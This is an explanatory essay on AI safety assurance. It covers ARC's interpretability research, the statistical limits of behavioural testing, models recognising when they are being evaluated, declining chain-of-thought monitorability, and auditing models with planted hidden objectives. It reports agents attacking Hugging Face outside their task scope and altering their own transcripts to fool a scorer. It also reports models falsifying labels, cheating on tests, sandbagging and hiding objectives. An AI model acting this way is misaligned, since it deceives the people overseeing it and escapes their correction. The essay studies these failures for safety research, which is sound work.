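ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, shows how hard trained networks can be to analyze. ARC has spent the most time on a family of recurrent networks that output the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. These networks read one number at a time and use the same weights at every step to update a few hidden neurons.

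The smallest model that ARC describes in detail has 10 parameters and takes two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so it only has to find the smaller one. It gets the answer wrong about once in 13,000 inputs. Because ReLU is piecewise linear, the difference between the model's two output scores always has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁. The coefficients a₀ and a₁ are always positive, but their values differ across six regions of the input plane.

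In four of the regions, the coefficients differ in a direction that cannot cause mistakes. In the other two they should be equal, and training made them equal to within about one part in 2,048. The model therefore makes mistakes only when the two numbers are almost identical. Such inputs make up about 1/(2π × 2,048) of the total, or one in 13,000, which closely matches the measured error rate. This calculation takes a few operations, while estimating the rate by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs.

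ARC also wants to know whether an explanation is complete, so it uses surprise accounting, which assigns each fact in the explanation a number of bits based on how unlikely the fact would be by chance. A fact with a 50% chance of being true counts as 1 bit, and a one-in-2,048 coincidence counts as 11.

| Fact about the 10-parameter model | Surprise |
|---|---|
| The signs of the ten weights, and whether four of them are larger or smaller than 1 | 14 bits |
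| Which coefficient is larger in each of four regions | 4 bits |
| The near-equality of the coefficients in two regions | 22 bits |
| Total | 40 bits |

ARC counts a model as fully understood if the total is no larger than the number of bits of selection that went into choosing its weights. Nobody has measured that number here, but 40 bits is plausible, because training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal to get such a low error rate. ARC understood the model well enough to write a perfectly accurate version by hand.

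The next model has 32 parameters, finds the second largest of three numbers, and is right 98.5% of the time. Going through its regions one by one would have used too many bits, so ARC grouped them using approximate symmetries in the weights. The estimate roughly matches the efficiency of sampling. ARC thinks it more or less understands this model, but is less sure of this than it is for the smaller one.

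This approach failed on a model with 432 parameters. The model has 16 hidden neurons, takes ten numbers as input, and is right 95.3% of the time. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps, so ARC looked for meaningful neurons instead and found five. One holds the largest earlier number, or zero if all of them are negative, and another holds how far the latest number exceeds that value. Two others use a maximum that leaves out one earlier number, which helps because leaving out the largest number makes the second largest the new maximum. ARC used this idea to build its own model with 22 hidden neurons and 99% accuracy.

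But most of the other 11 neurons in the trained model have dense connections that ARC could not interpret. ARC also had no explanation of how the errors in its approximate descriptions add up. So although it had a good idea of how the task can be done and how some of the neurons help, it could not calculate the model's 95.3% accuracy from the weights.

ARC challenged other researchers to estimate this model's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does, and wrote that success would be a major research breakthrough. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a solution. Keane, a reader who analysed what appears to be the same model, sorted its neurons into types such as "comparators" and "wave neurons". Like ARC, Keane found that neuron 7 compares numbers with the running maximum, but added that there was definitely more to understand.

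This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to fully reverse-engineer a frontier model. A model with a trillion parameters is more than two billion times larger than one with 432, and language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo. The result is weaker evidence against ARC's plan, which depends on an algorithm finding explanations that no person could find or read. But nobody has yet shown an algorithm that does this, even for the 432-parameter model.

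### Whether explanations always exist

The plan assumes that an explanation exists. ARC bases this assumption on an idea from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who proposed that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s instead of 10%, mathematicians would expect to find out why.

Neyman's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns this into an exact conjecture about reversible circuits, which never send two different inputs to the same output. Each circuit maps 3n bits to 3n bits. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

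When n = 10, the circuit has 30 bits, and 2²⁰ inputs (about a million) end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved randomly, each of these inputs would have a 1-in-1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros. The expected number of such cases would be 1,024, and the chance of having none would be about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or roughly 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. A circuit with none almost certainly has a special structure. For example, it might flip every bit, so that every input ending in ten zeros produces an output ending in ten ones.

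The conjecture is that some fast checking program can recognise all such structure. Given a suitable short piece of advice, the program would accept any circuit with the property, but it would reject 99% of random circuits whatever advice it was given.

If the figure were 100% instead of 99%, the program would never accept a circuit without the property, so the advice would amount to a short proof. The conjecture would then be equivalent to NP = co-NP, which most complexity theorists reject. Because the conjecture allows the program to be wrong about a few circuits, every outrageous coincidence could have a short explanation, even if some have no short proof. That would give mechanistic estimates an important advantage over formal verification.

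Nobody has proved the conjecture, and Neyman suspects that if it is true, it cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics. It might be easier to refute. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, given a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself, so a counterexample to one of those would count against the original. Neyman writes that if the conjecture is false, ARC may lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense and change direction.

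Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, propose a version of the conjecture for neural networks. It needs random networks that behave like random functions, so that different inputs give nearly independent outputs. They show that very wide networks do this if the activation function's average output is zero when its input follows a bell curve. Subtracting about 0.4 from ReLU's output makes it meet this condition. The coincidence would then be that no input in a given set makes every output negative. They argue that if the conjecture is false, inscrutable circuits may be common, and people should expect to find them inside AI models.

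### Programs that hide how they work

Even if every model has an explanation, the finished weights may not be enough to find it. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This technique scrambles a program to hide how it works without changing its behaviour. More precisely, if two programs have the same size and behaviour, nobody with realistic computing power can tell which one a scrambled version came from.

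A neural network is also a program. ARC accepts that if someone scrambled a model in this way, standard analysis of its weights would be hopeless in the worst case. Dunbar and Aaronson likewise note that cryptography can hide what is inside an arbitrary AI model.

Testing would not necessarily help. Neyman imagines a model that acts catastrophically when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Nobody knows how to factor that number, so no tester could write the prompt that triggers the behavior. An analyst reading an ordinary program might notice the code that multiplies two numbers and compares the product with RSA-2048, but obfuscation could hide that code.

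ARC's answer is to watch the model during training. Someone who sees a program before it is scrambled can know what it does, even if the scrambled version is unreadable. Similarly, a tool that followed training from the start could record each piece of structure as it formed. ARC believes any method that must withstand deliberate concealment needs to do this, but it does not claim to have shown that this would be enough.

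The limit concerns what is possible, and no one has proved that ordinary training obfuscates anything. Still, the limit affects who could check a model. A developer could follow its own training runs, but an outside auditor who received only the finished weights, or anyone who downloaded an open-weight model, would have no record of the training.

### What is still missing

In ARC's full plan, a tool would monitor training, turn the structure it finds into advice, and use that advice to estimate the probability of catastrophe. The developer would then train the model to lower the estimate. But this training would favor weights that make the estimate wrongly low as well as weights that make the model safe.

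ARC has working estimators only for the simplest networks, and it says three other pieces are missing. The most important is a way to find and describe structure in trained weights. In its account of the plan, ARC admits that it does not fully understand a single nontrivial example, and that continued failure to find good ones would be "a huge red flag".

The plan also has to work for real inputs. The results so far assume inputs that follow a known formula, but no formula describes what people type into a chatbot. Nobody can work out from a model's weights how often its users ask for help with homework, so ARC accepts that this has to be measured by sampling. It argues that sampling real inputs is safe because training shapes the model to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, while nothing has shaped the world that way. That argument is reasonable for homework questions but less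 so for attackers, who choose their prompts to make the model fail.

Finally, ARC needs a mathematical function that scores exactly how good or bad an outcome is. This is the specification problem again, and in ARC's account, it is the most neglected part of the agenda. Neyman provisionally proposes a catastrophe detector made of several AI models that investigate each output at length, but a more capable model might learn to deceive it. ARC hopes eventually to notice when an output passes the detector for an unusual reason, but nobody has managed to state that idea as a precise conjecture, and ARC has mostly set it aside.

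### The odds

Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in August 2026, divides the project into two bets in *Returning to ARC*. The first is that everything a network does has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour, which training does automatically. Christiano puts this at less than 50-50. Mathematicians have usually managed to explain the patterns they discovered by hand, but training finds far more complicated ones.

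Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. Those goals are to explain trained models automatically and efficiently, handle models trained on real-world data, and make estimates good enough to answer questions that sampling cannot. Christiano considers the work well worth pursuing as a backup in case existing safety methods break down.

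The estimate comes from the project's leader, who chose the project over many alternatives, so a less committed observer might well give a lower figure. But ARC's bet is unusually easy to check. Christiano thinks that if the bet is going to fail, ARC has a significant probability of finding out within 6 to 12 months, which means by August 2027.

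## The argument that safety assurance will stay fragile

ARC may need months to find out whether its bet has failed, but developers are releasing frontier models now and need some basis for believing that these models are safe. Assurance means justified confidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and it is fragile if one new finding could overturn it. Much of the pessimism about verification comes down to this argument:

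1. Someone must show that a widely used frontier model fails catastrophically only extremely rarely.
2. Behavioural testing cannot show this.
3. Capable models may behave differently in tests, and their written reasoning may reveal less than it used to.
4. Only evidence about a model's mechanism could close the gap.
5. Mechanistic methods will not scale to frontier models in time.

Therefore, assurance against catastrophe will stay fragile.

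The third premise reinforces the second. Testing has statistical limits even if models never notice they are being tested, and test awareness makes those limits worse.

### How rare is rare enough

Suppose a model handles a billion requests a day, and society will accept a 1% chance per year that one of them leads to a catastrophe. At 365 billion requests a year, the chance of catastrophe per request has to stay below about 3 in 100 trillion. The 1% is a value judgement, but accepting 10% would only raise the limit to about 3 in 10 trillion.

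A critic can fairly say that this overstates the requirement, because most requests give a model no chance to cause a catastrophe. If only one request in a million does, there are 365,000 dangerous occasions a year, and the tolerable failure rate on those occasions is about one in 36 million, which is much less strict but still demanding.

The calculation also assumes that people know which occasions are dangerous. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Behind the Curtain* that in July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be solving a benchmark knowingly attacked the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. Few people would have listed a benchmark run as dangerous. Safeguards around the model also relax the requirement, but by less if they tend to fail when the model does.

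### What a clean test record can show

If a model fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n trials without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

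| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day this allows at a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 54,218 | 1 in 18,000 | 55,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 1 billion | 3 in a billion | 3 |

The true number of failures may be zero in every row, but the tests cannot rule out the figure in the last column. To support a failure rate of one in 36 million on dangerous occasions, a developer would need about 110 million tests without a failure, each convincingly imitating such an occasion.

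The second row comes from a real case. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI had it redo the last turn of each of 54,218 past tasks that employees gave to Codex, the company's coding agent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that an AI monitor rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers acts such as disabling a monitoring system or deleting cloud data without asking. Astra received 34 flags at that level, compared with 73 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Nothing reached level 4, which covers behaviour that seems to be part of a broader misaligned plan.

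This test is large and unusually realistic, and its bound for level 4 is about one in 18,000. That bound assumes the monitor catches every real case, and it would double if the monitor caught only half of them. Each trial was also a single turn, so the test could have missed a plan that unfolded over many turns.

Engineers faced the same problem with aircraft software. Regulators want a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no practical amount of testing can establish such a rate. By the rule of three, testing would have to run for three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies tested in parallel would still need 340 years.

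Butler and Finelli also rejected the popular shortcut of having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the versions vote. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both should fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But experiments had found that separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs, and showing that two versions fail together that rarely takes as much testing as showing that one version fails that rarely.

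Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion that year in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They pointed out that if a program has run for some time without failing, and we know nothing else about it, the odds that it will run for the same time again are only about even. If we start by treating every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the chance of another n clean runs after the first n is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or just over half. By this reasoning, Astra has roughly even odds of completing another 54,218 tasks without a level 4 flag.

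Prior knowledge can improve those odds, but then most of the confidence comes from the prior knowledge. Littlewood and Strigini showed that a thousand hours of testing can leave an assessor confident that a program will run for a million hours only if the assessor was nearly that confident before the testing.

AI developers have one advantage over aircraft makers in that they can run tests quickly and in parallel. A company that serves a billion requests a day has the computing power for a billion tests, but it lacks a billion different realistic situations and a reliable way to judge what the model did in each.

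Testers can also concentrate on the hardest cases, hoping that a model that passes those will pass easier ones. OpenAI did this by planting forbidden targets next to the most difficult problems in a hacking benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden targets in 55.4% of runs, and Astra did so in none. A natural inference is that Astra also stays within its instructions when the temptation is weaker.

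But the same system card includes results from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which gave Astra simulated hacking challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the intended scope in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled it out more explicitly, that fell to 2 of 500. A test can be the hardest in one respect but not in another. OpenAI warns that its own result of zero does not establish how Astra would behave elsewhere.

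Even a small change in a prompt's wording can affect how often a model misbehaves. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave Astra a simulated research task and found that it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. When the prompt explained what harm inaccurate data would do, it falsified none in 20,000 runs. Someone who had seen only the second result could have claimed an upper bound of 0.015% on the falsification rate, less than a tenth of the rate under the first prompt.

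### Behaviour under observation

The rule of three works only if tests are a fair sample of real use. They aren't if the model can tell when it is being tested and behaves differently as a result.

This was already a problem in 2025. Anthropic's report on Claude Haiku 4.5 left out the full results of one set of extreme scenarios, which involved blackmail and attempted murder. The model had often remarked that it was being tested, so the company did not trust the results to represent real situations (quoted in Willison, 2025).

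Newer models notice more often that they are being evaluated. Apollo found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra did so in 50.6% of samples. Because of this high awareness and because it had only three days for testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

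Anthropic has found that its models do not always say when they think they are being tested, so counting such remarks is not enough. For Claude Mythos 5.2, the company therefore had an investigator use interpretability tools to look for this awareness in the model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of audit transcripts, the model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a concrete choice. The figure for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. But according to cheema, Anthropic gives little indication of how the choices changed.

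That complaint points to a serious objection to the third premise: a model can recognise a test and still behave exactly as it would have otherwise, which is what Anthropic asks of Claude. OpenAI's results offer some support for this objection. Astra mentioned being tested in 9.6% of the simulated Codex tasks. It still received about 57% fewer level 3 flags than its predecessor when OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model mentioned being tested, so stated awareness, at least, does not explain the improvement.

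For some models, though, awareness of being tested changes behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in a tempting test environment. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour cut this to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but it fits the earlier finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more when researchers suppressed its recognition of tests.

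Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. AISI notes that Astra often considered whether the hacking challenges were simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. If Astra attacks only targets it correctly believes to be fake, the 60 attacks are much weaker evidence about what it would do to real ones. AISI was still investigating this when the system card was published.

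The bias could go either way, and its size is unknown. Suppose a model passes 10,000 tests but mentions being tested in 41% of them. Discarding those leaves 5,900 tests and raises the upper bound on its failure rate from 0.03% to 0.05%, which is tolerable. The larger worry is that the model may recognize other tests without saying so, because nobody knows how many of the remaining tests to discard.

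### What written reasoning still reveals

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and people or other models can read it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper with contributors from several competing companies, recommended monitoring this text as an imperfect but promising safeguard, and warned that it might be fragile.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how useful this text can be. One agent had written that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope, but that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. Without those sentences, investigators might have struggled to establish whether the agent understood what it was doing.

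AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. By this standard, GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor. OpenAI found that its chains of thought were shorter, were more often empty or nearly so, and contained less evidence of misbehaviour. Most of the gap closed when Astra reasoned at length. But Astra can also do much more without writing out its reasoning. AISI's tests suggested that the length of task it can manage this way may have grown about tenfold.

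Anthropic reported a similar change in Mythos 5.2, so the problem is not limited to one company. AISI has tracked these properties in its tests of unreleased models, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. Its earlier report, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), drew on 25 expert interviews and predicted such a decline unless developers intervened. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also expects models' thoughts to keep getting harder to monitor.

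Some evidence gives reason to be less alarmed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that the evidence of Astra avoiding detection comes largely from tests in which researchers told it to, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. OpenAI also found no sign that the model can hide the reasoning it needs for a hard task inside unrelated text, so the most demanding kinds of misconduct should still leave a readable trace. OpenAI's monitors can check actions as well as reasoning, and Astra's actions were somewhat easier to judge than its predecessor's. Taylor, speaking personally, calls present oversight "Not great, not terrible". An earlier study, *Monitoring Monitorability*, found frontier models generally, though not perfectly, monitorable.

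These points make a good case that Astra was not an emergency, but they are less reassuring about the trend. OpenAI expects that similar declines in future generations would soon make it much less confident of detecting many kinds of misbehaviour. It accepts weaker monitoring mainly on the grounds that the model is better aligned, but the evidence for that comes largely from the kind of tests that models increasingly recognise. Monitoring was supposed to catch what testing missed, and both are now getting weaker in the same models.

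### The comparison with medicine and aviation

The fourth premise, that only evidence about mechanism could close the gap, seems to set a stricter standard than medicine does. People took aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain, and doctors still lack a complete account of general anaesthesia. Drug trials also leave some risks unmeasured. By the rule of three, if none of 3,000 people in a trial suffers a given side effect, its rate could still be one in 1,000, and regulators watch for rarer effects after approval. It is unclear why AI should have to meet a higher standard.

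The usual reply is that drugs and aircraft behave the same way whether or not they are being tested. But a frontier model may recognise its tests, and its developer may have trained it on similar ones. When testers find a failure, the developer usually keeps training the model until the failure disappears, which may remove the cause or only teach the model to pass that particular test.

The reply holds for aspirin but less well for medicine as a whole. Bacteria adapt to antibiotics, so a drug that worked in its trials can stop working. Doctors cope by tracking resistance and changing treatments, without a complete model of bacterial evolution. Perhaps developers could cope with adaptive models in the same way.

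Withdrawing a product after the first reports of harm works when the harm arrives gradually, as when a bad drug injures patients one at a time. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so a flaw could affect millions of copies on the same day, and if the result is a catastrophe, the first report may come too late.

Aviation is a weaker counterexample than it looks, because engineers know a great deal about how aircraft work. They can calculate the loads on a wing and how quickly a crack will grow in it. People write flight software line by line, and others can read it. This knowledge provides much of the prior confidence that Littlewood and Strigini argue cannot come from testing.

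Still, "only" is too strong. A verified gatekeeper or a strict limit on permissions can rule out some catastrophes regardless of what is in the weights. Developers also have indirect evidence about the model itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely. It cites experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, an analysis of how Anthropic's models were trained, and the company's alignment tests. The report draws a weaker conclusion from each line of evidence on its own, such as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

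Four modest arguments can together make a strong one if they would fail for different reasons. But the report also lists the possibility that test awareness is more common than Anthropic believes. That would directly weaken the argument from alignment tests, and it would weaken the argument from experience with earlier models to the extent that this experience came from similar tests. As with Butler and Finelli's voting programs, it is hard to show that the arguments would not fail together.

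A narrower premise survives these objections, namely that mechanistic evidence is the only known kind that could show a freely usable, general-purpose model to have a failure rate far below what testing can establish. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, seems to be moving towards this view. VandeHei and Allen quote Hubinger as writing that alignment auditing is "starting to get really hard" and will need new techniques, such as ones based on interpretability. Even mechanistic evidence might not be sufficient, since a valid proof can still rest on a flawed specification.

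### Whether AI will do the research in time

The fifth premise is a forecast. Formal proofs, replacement networks and mechanistic estimates are all far from working on a frontier model. The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have moved towards more immediate work, and even ARC's leader thinks ARC will probably not reach its most ambitious goals in time. If only human researchers were working on the problem, the premise would be fairly likely to hold.

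The best reason to doubt that safety assurance will stay fragile is that AI may do the verification work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, which mathematicians had expected to take years. A forecast based on how fast people work could therefore be badly wrong.

But when an AI formalises a known proof, a computer checks each step, and the AI can keep trying until every step passes. Much of the work on verification has no such check, and someone has to decide which line of research to pursue for the next six months. An AI that is excellent at formal mathematics may still be poor at making that decision.

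How much this matters depends on the route. Formal proof is the most favourable, and ARC's estimates are nearly as favourable. ARC's researchers failed to find a way to calculate the accuracy of the 432-parameter model. An agent could propose thousands of ways, and sampling would immediately show which gave nearly the right answer. If AI makes the fifth premise false, it will probably do so first on problems like this one.

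It is less likely to start with specifications, or with showing that an explanation has left out nothing important, because the AI's own judgement would be part of the evidence there, and the AI is itself an unverified model. Astra's falsified labels are a small example of the risk, since it was supposed to be helping with research in that task. People may have little choice but to rely on such help. VandeHei and Allen report that outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had so much evidence to read that they had to "heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents they considered often unreliable.

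Whether verification arrives "in time" also depends on how quickly models advance. AI is most useful for research with clear scores, such as making models more capable. If AI makes both verification and capability research ten times faster, verification will reach today's models much sooner but may be no closer to the models then in use. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) finds that rapid progress has already outpaced several of developers' risk management practices. As of December 2026, the fifth premise is more likely true than false, but a single good result could change its likelihood more than that of any other premise.

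### What fragile assurance looks like

If the argument succeeds, it shows that the evidence for a model's safety will stay fragile. The model could still be perfectly safe, even if nobody could show it. The conclusion also depends on how the model is used. A developer who lets a model summarise documents, with no access to anything else, does not need to show a failure rate as low as one in 36 million.

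Astra is a good example of how assurance can weaken for the most capable models in wide use. OpenAI had made readable reasoning a core goal of its research, yet this safeguard weakened within one model generation. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not train the model in a way that directly rewarded concealment, and it was still looking for the cause of some of the changes when it released the model.

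In the system card, OpenAI promised not to accept a further decline beyond some limit unless it has new ways to show that alignment carries over to unfamiliar situations. It did not specify the limit there, but planned to share more about its approach in the following months. Pachocki has written that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. The Stack reports that about a day later, OpenAI announced it would roll out Astra to all paying subscribers.

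## What partial verification can support

Mechanistic evidence can be useful long before it can prove a model safe. Partial verification covers only some of a system's properties, parts or inputs, or raises confidence without proof, and developers can already do some of it on frontier models. How much it supports depends mainly on whether it finds a problem, as Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argued in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025). Nanda is optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little" (quoted in Henry, *Whatever the Odds*, 2026).

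### Why finding nothing says little

Suppose auditors find a group of neurons that becomes active just before a model plants a security flaw in code. They then write a prompt that activates those neurons, and the flaw appears. Anyone can confirm this result by running the prompt, no matter how little the auditors understand about the rest of the model. If the auditors search and find nothing, their conclusion could be wrong because of something they overlooked or misread.

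In a July 2025 interview, Robert Wiblin raised the concern with Nanda that even if researchers understood 90% of a model, the deception could be in the other 10%. A new model might also deceive in a way that leaves different traces from those in older models. Nanda replied with an example of a convincing result that had a second explanation. Researchers had edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it even gave train directions to Rome. They seemed to have replaced a stored fact. But the edit may only have added a new record strong enough to override the old one, because the model also answered "Rome" when the tower was mentioned before a question about Barack Obama's birthplace. An auditor who asked only about the tower would have concluded that the edit had erased the original fact.

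One commenter on Nanda's post suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, along with any deception it contained. Nanda doubted that such an understanding would be complete enough, because the exact sizes of activations can carry information that a feature's label doesn't mention, and many parts that make sense separately may do something unexpected together. Researchers are also far from understanding that much of a model. Another participant knew of no explanation that accounted for more than 20% to 50% of even the small part of a model it described.

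Apparent evidence of misconduct by a model also needs checking. Commenting on the same post, a researcher who works on controlling untrusted AI doubted that evidence from internals alone would persuade anyone else that a model was deceptive. Researchers can address that doubt by finding a prompt that triggers the behaviour. Without one, a suspicious feature is only a reason to investigate further.

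A clean audit is more informative when people know how often the method finds problems that are there. To measure this, researchers can plant problems in models and ask auditors who don't know what was planted to look for them. If the auditors find all n planted problems, their detection rate is above d with 95% confidence, where dⁿ = 0.05. Finding 29 out of 29 supports a detection rate of at least 90%, and supporting 99% requires finding 299 out of 299. The detection rate can then be used to calculate how much a clean audit should lower the estimated risk. But the rate applies only to problems like the planted ones, and nobody yet has a collection of frontier models that came to scheme on their own to test auditors on.

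### Games with planted problems

In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to seek high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring and to hide that objective. Four teams searched for the objective without knowing what it was, and three found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026, *AuditBench*). In another auditing exercise that year, auditors with only black-box access could not identify the models that were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests of ability.

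One objective and four teams give a very rough estimate of a detection rate, and people who know the answer cannot play the game again. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the teams with an AI agent and the single model with 56. They began with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, and gave each copy one of 14 hidden behaviours. These included a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions and a habit of giving only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. All of them then learned to keep it secret by imitating discreet answers, and for half of them the training also penalised confessions.

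The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses at its secret. A run succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tools were black-box ones in which a second AI wrote many varied prompts. One of these, which had the model continue raw text instead of chatting, raised the success rate to 58.0%. The effect of the five white-box tools depended on how the model had learned its secret.

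| Source of the behaviour | Training in secrecy | Average effect of white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Imitation | Less than one percentage point |
| Documents | Imitation and penalties | Down 3.5 points |
| Conversations | Imitation and penalties | Down 3.8 points |

These averages include one tool that consistently made results worse. It pushed the model's activations in a direction associated with honesty, which often produced false confessions of misalignment. The investigator wasted effort on these false leads, and its overall success rate fell to 22.3%.

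Sparse autoencoders did better on one model that was sceptical of AI regulation. They showed active features for AI governance and criticism of government, which led the investigator to ask about specific policies. It identified the behaviour in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 using chat alone and 15 of 16 using two of the black-box tools. On a model that rigged its code to pass tests, the autoencoders provided a useful clue by showing features for competitive programming problems, but the investigator missed its significance and asked generic coding questions.

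The experiment does not establish that reading internals adds little. Haiku 4.5 was a small model from 2025. Sheshadri and colleagues found that how they packaged a tool for the investigator mattered as much as the tool itself, and they think packaging may matter less as AI agents become more capable. A commenter on Nanda's post noted that companies train commercial models much harder to seem friendly than researchers train their test models. A commercial model's outputs may therefore reveal less than those in the experiment, while its internals may still be informative. But narrow training tends to leave a compact trace, so reading internals may detect planted behaviours more easily than ones that develop gradually.

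For the models trained on conversations and penalties, success averaged 22.2% across the tools, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. A clean audit of such a model would be weak evidence of safety, since this investigator would usually miss a problem that was there. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that benchmarks built around one kind of training could create false confidence in tools that fail on harder cases.

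### Reading activations as text

One limitation of most white-box tools is that only specialists can interpret their results. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges this about the company's earlier tools, including sparse autoencoders. Two newer kinds of tool produce sentences instead. An activation oracle, introduced in late 2025, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Natural language autoencoders, which followed in May 2026, describe an activation without needing a question.

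Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave natural language autoencoders to AI agents investigating, from start to finish, a model deliberately trained to be misaligned. These agents did better than those with the baseline tools, and could succeed without seeing the data that had made the model misaligned. That would help an outside auditor who has no access to the developer's training data. However, the test covered only one model with a planted problem, so the result is little evidence of the detection rate elsewhere.

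The same method can estimate how often Claude recognises a test without saying so. The blog post *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports signs in Claude's activations that it recognised a test on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. The figure was under 1% in real conversations that users had agreed to share for training. This contrast is reassuring about false alarms, because a tool that wrote "this is a test" indiscriminately would have done so in ordinary conversations too. But it doesn't show how many cases the tool missed, so the true figure for the benchmark could be well above 26%.

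The descriptions can also contain false claims, and they vary with the layer researchers examine. The post therefore recommends confirming a recurring theme by other means before treating it as an audit finding.

Anthropic's researchers are also improving tools that list concepts instead of writing sentences. One, the Jacobian lens, calculates how small changes in a layer's activations affect the model's later computation, and averages the result over many positions in many texts. Some positions give very noisy results. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that groups similar activations and largely discards the groups that give poor readings. This version reveals the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning better than the original, though they ask readers to treat the work as preliminary.

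Anthropic now runs production monitors built on tools that turn activations into text. These white-box monitors can catch reasoning that a model never writes down, which matters more as written reasoning becomes less informative. But Lindsey's team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a main line of defence, so an alarm is a reason to investigate, but the lack of one does not justify relaxing any other safeguard.

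### What investigators could see in 2026

Anthropic also used interpretability to investigate real incidents in 2026, but investigators of the best-known incident, at OpenAI, had no access to the model's internals. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risk, spent six days at OpenAI after its agents attacked Hugging Face. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that they worked from about 1,300 transcripts, the agents' written reasoning, and a message board the agents had used. The agents had researched how to alter their own transcripts because they expected a scorer to read them. METR found small successful alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and could not rule out better ones it had missed.

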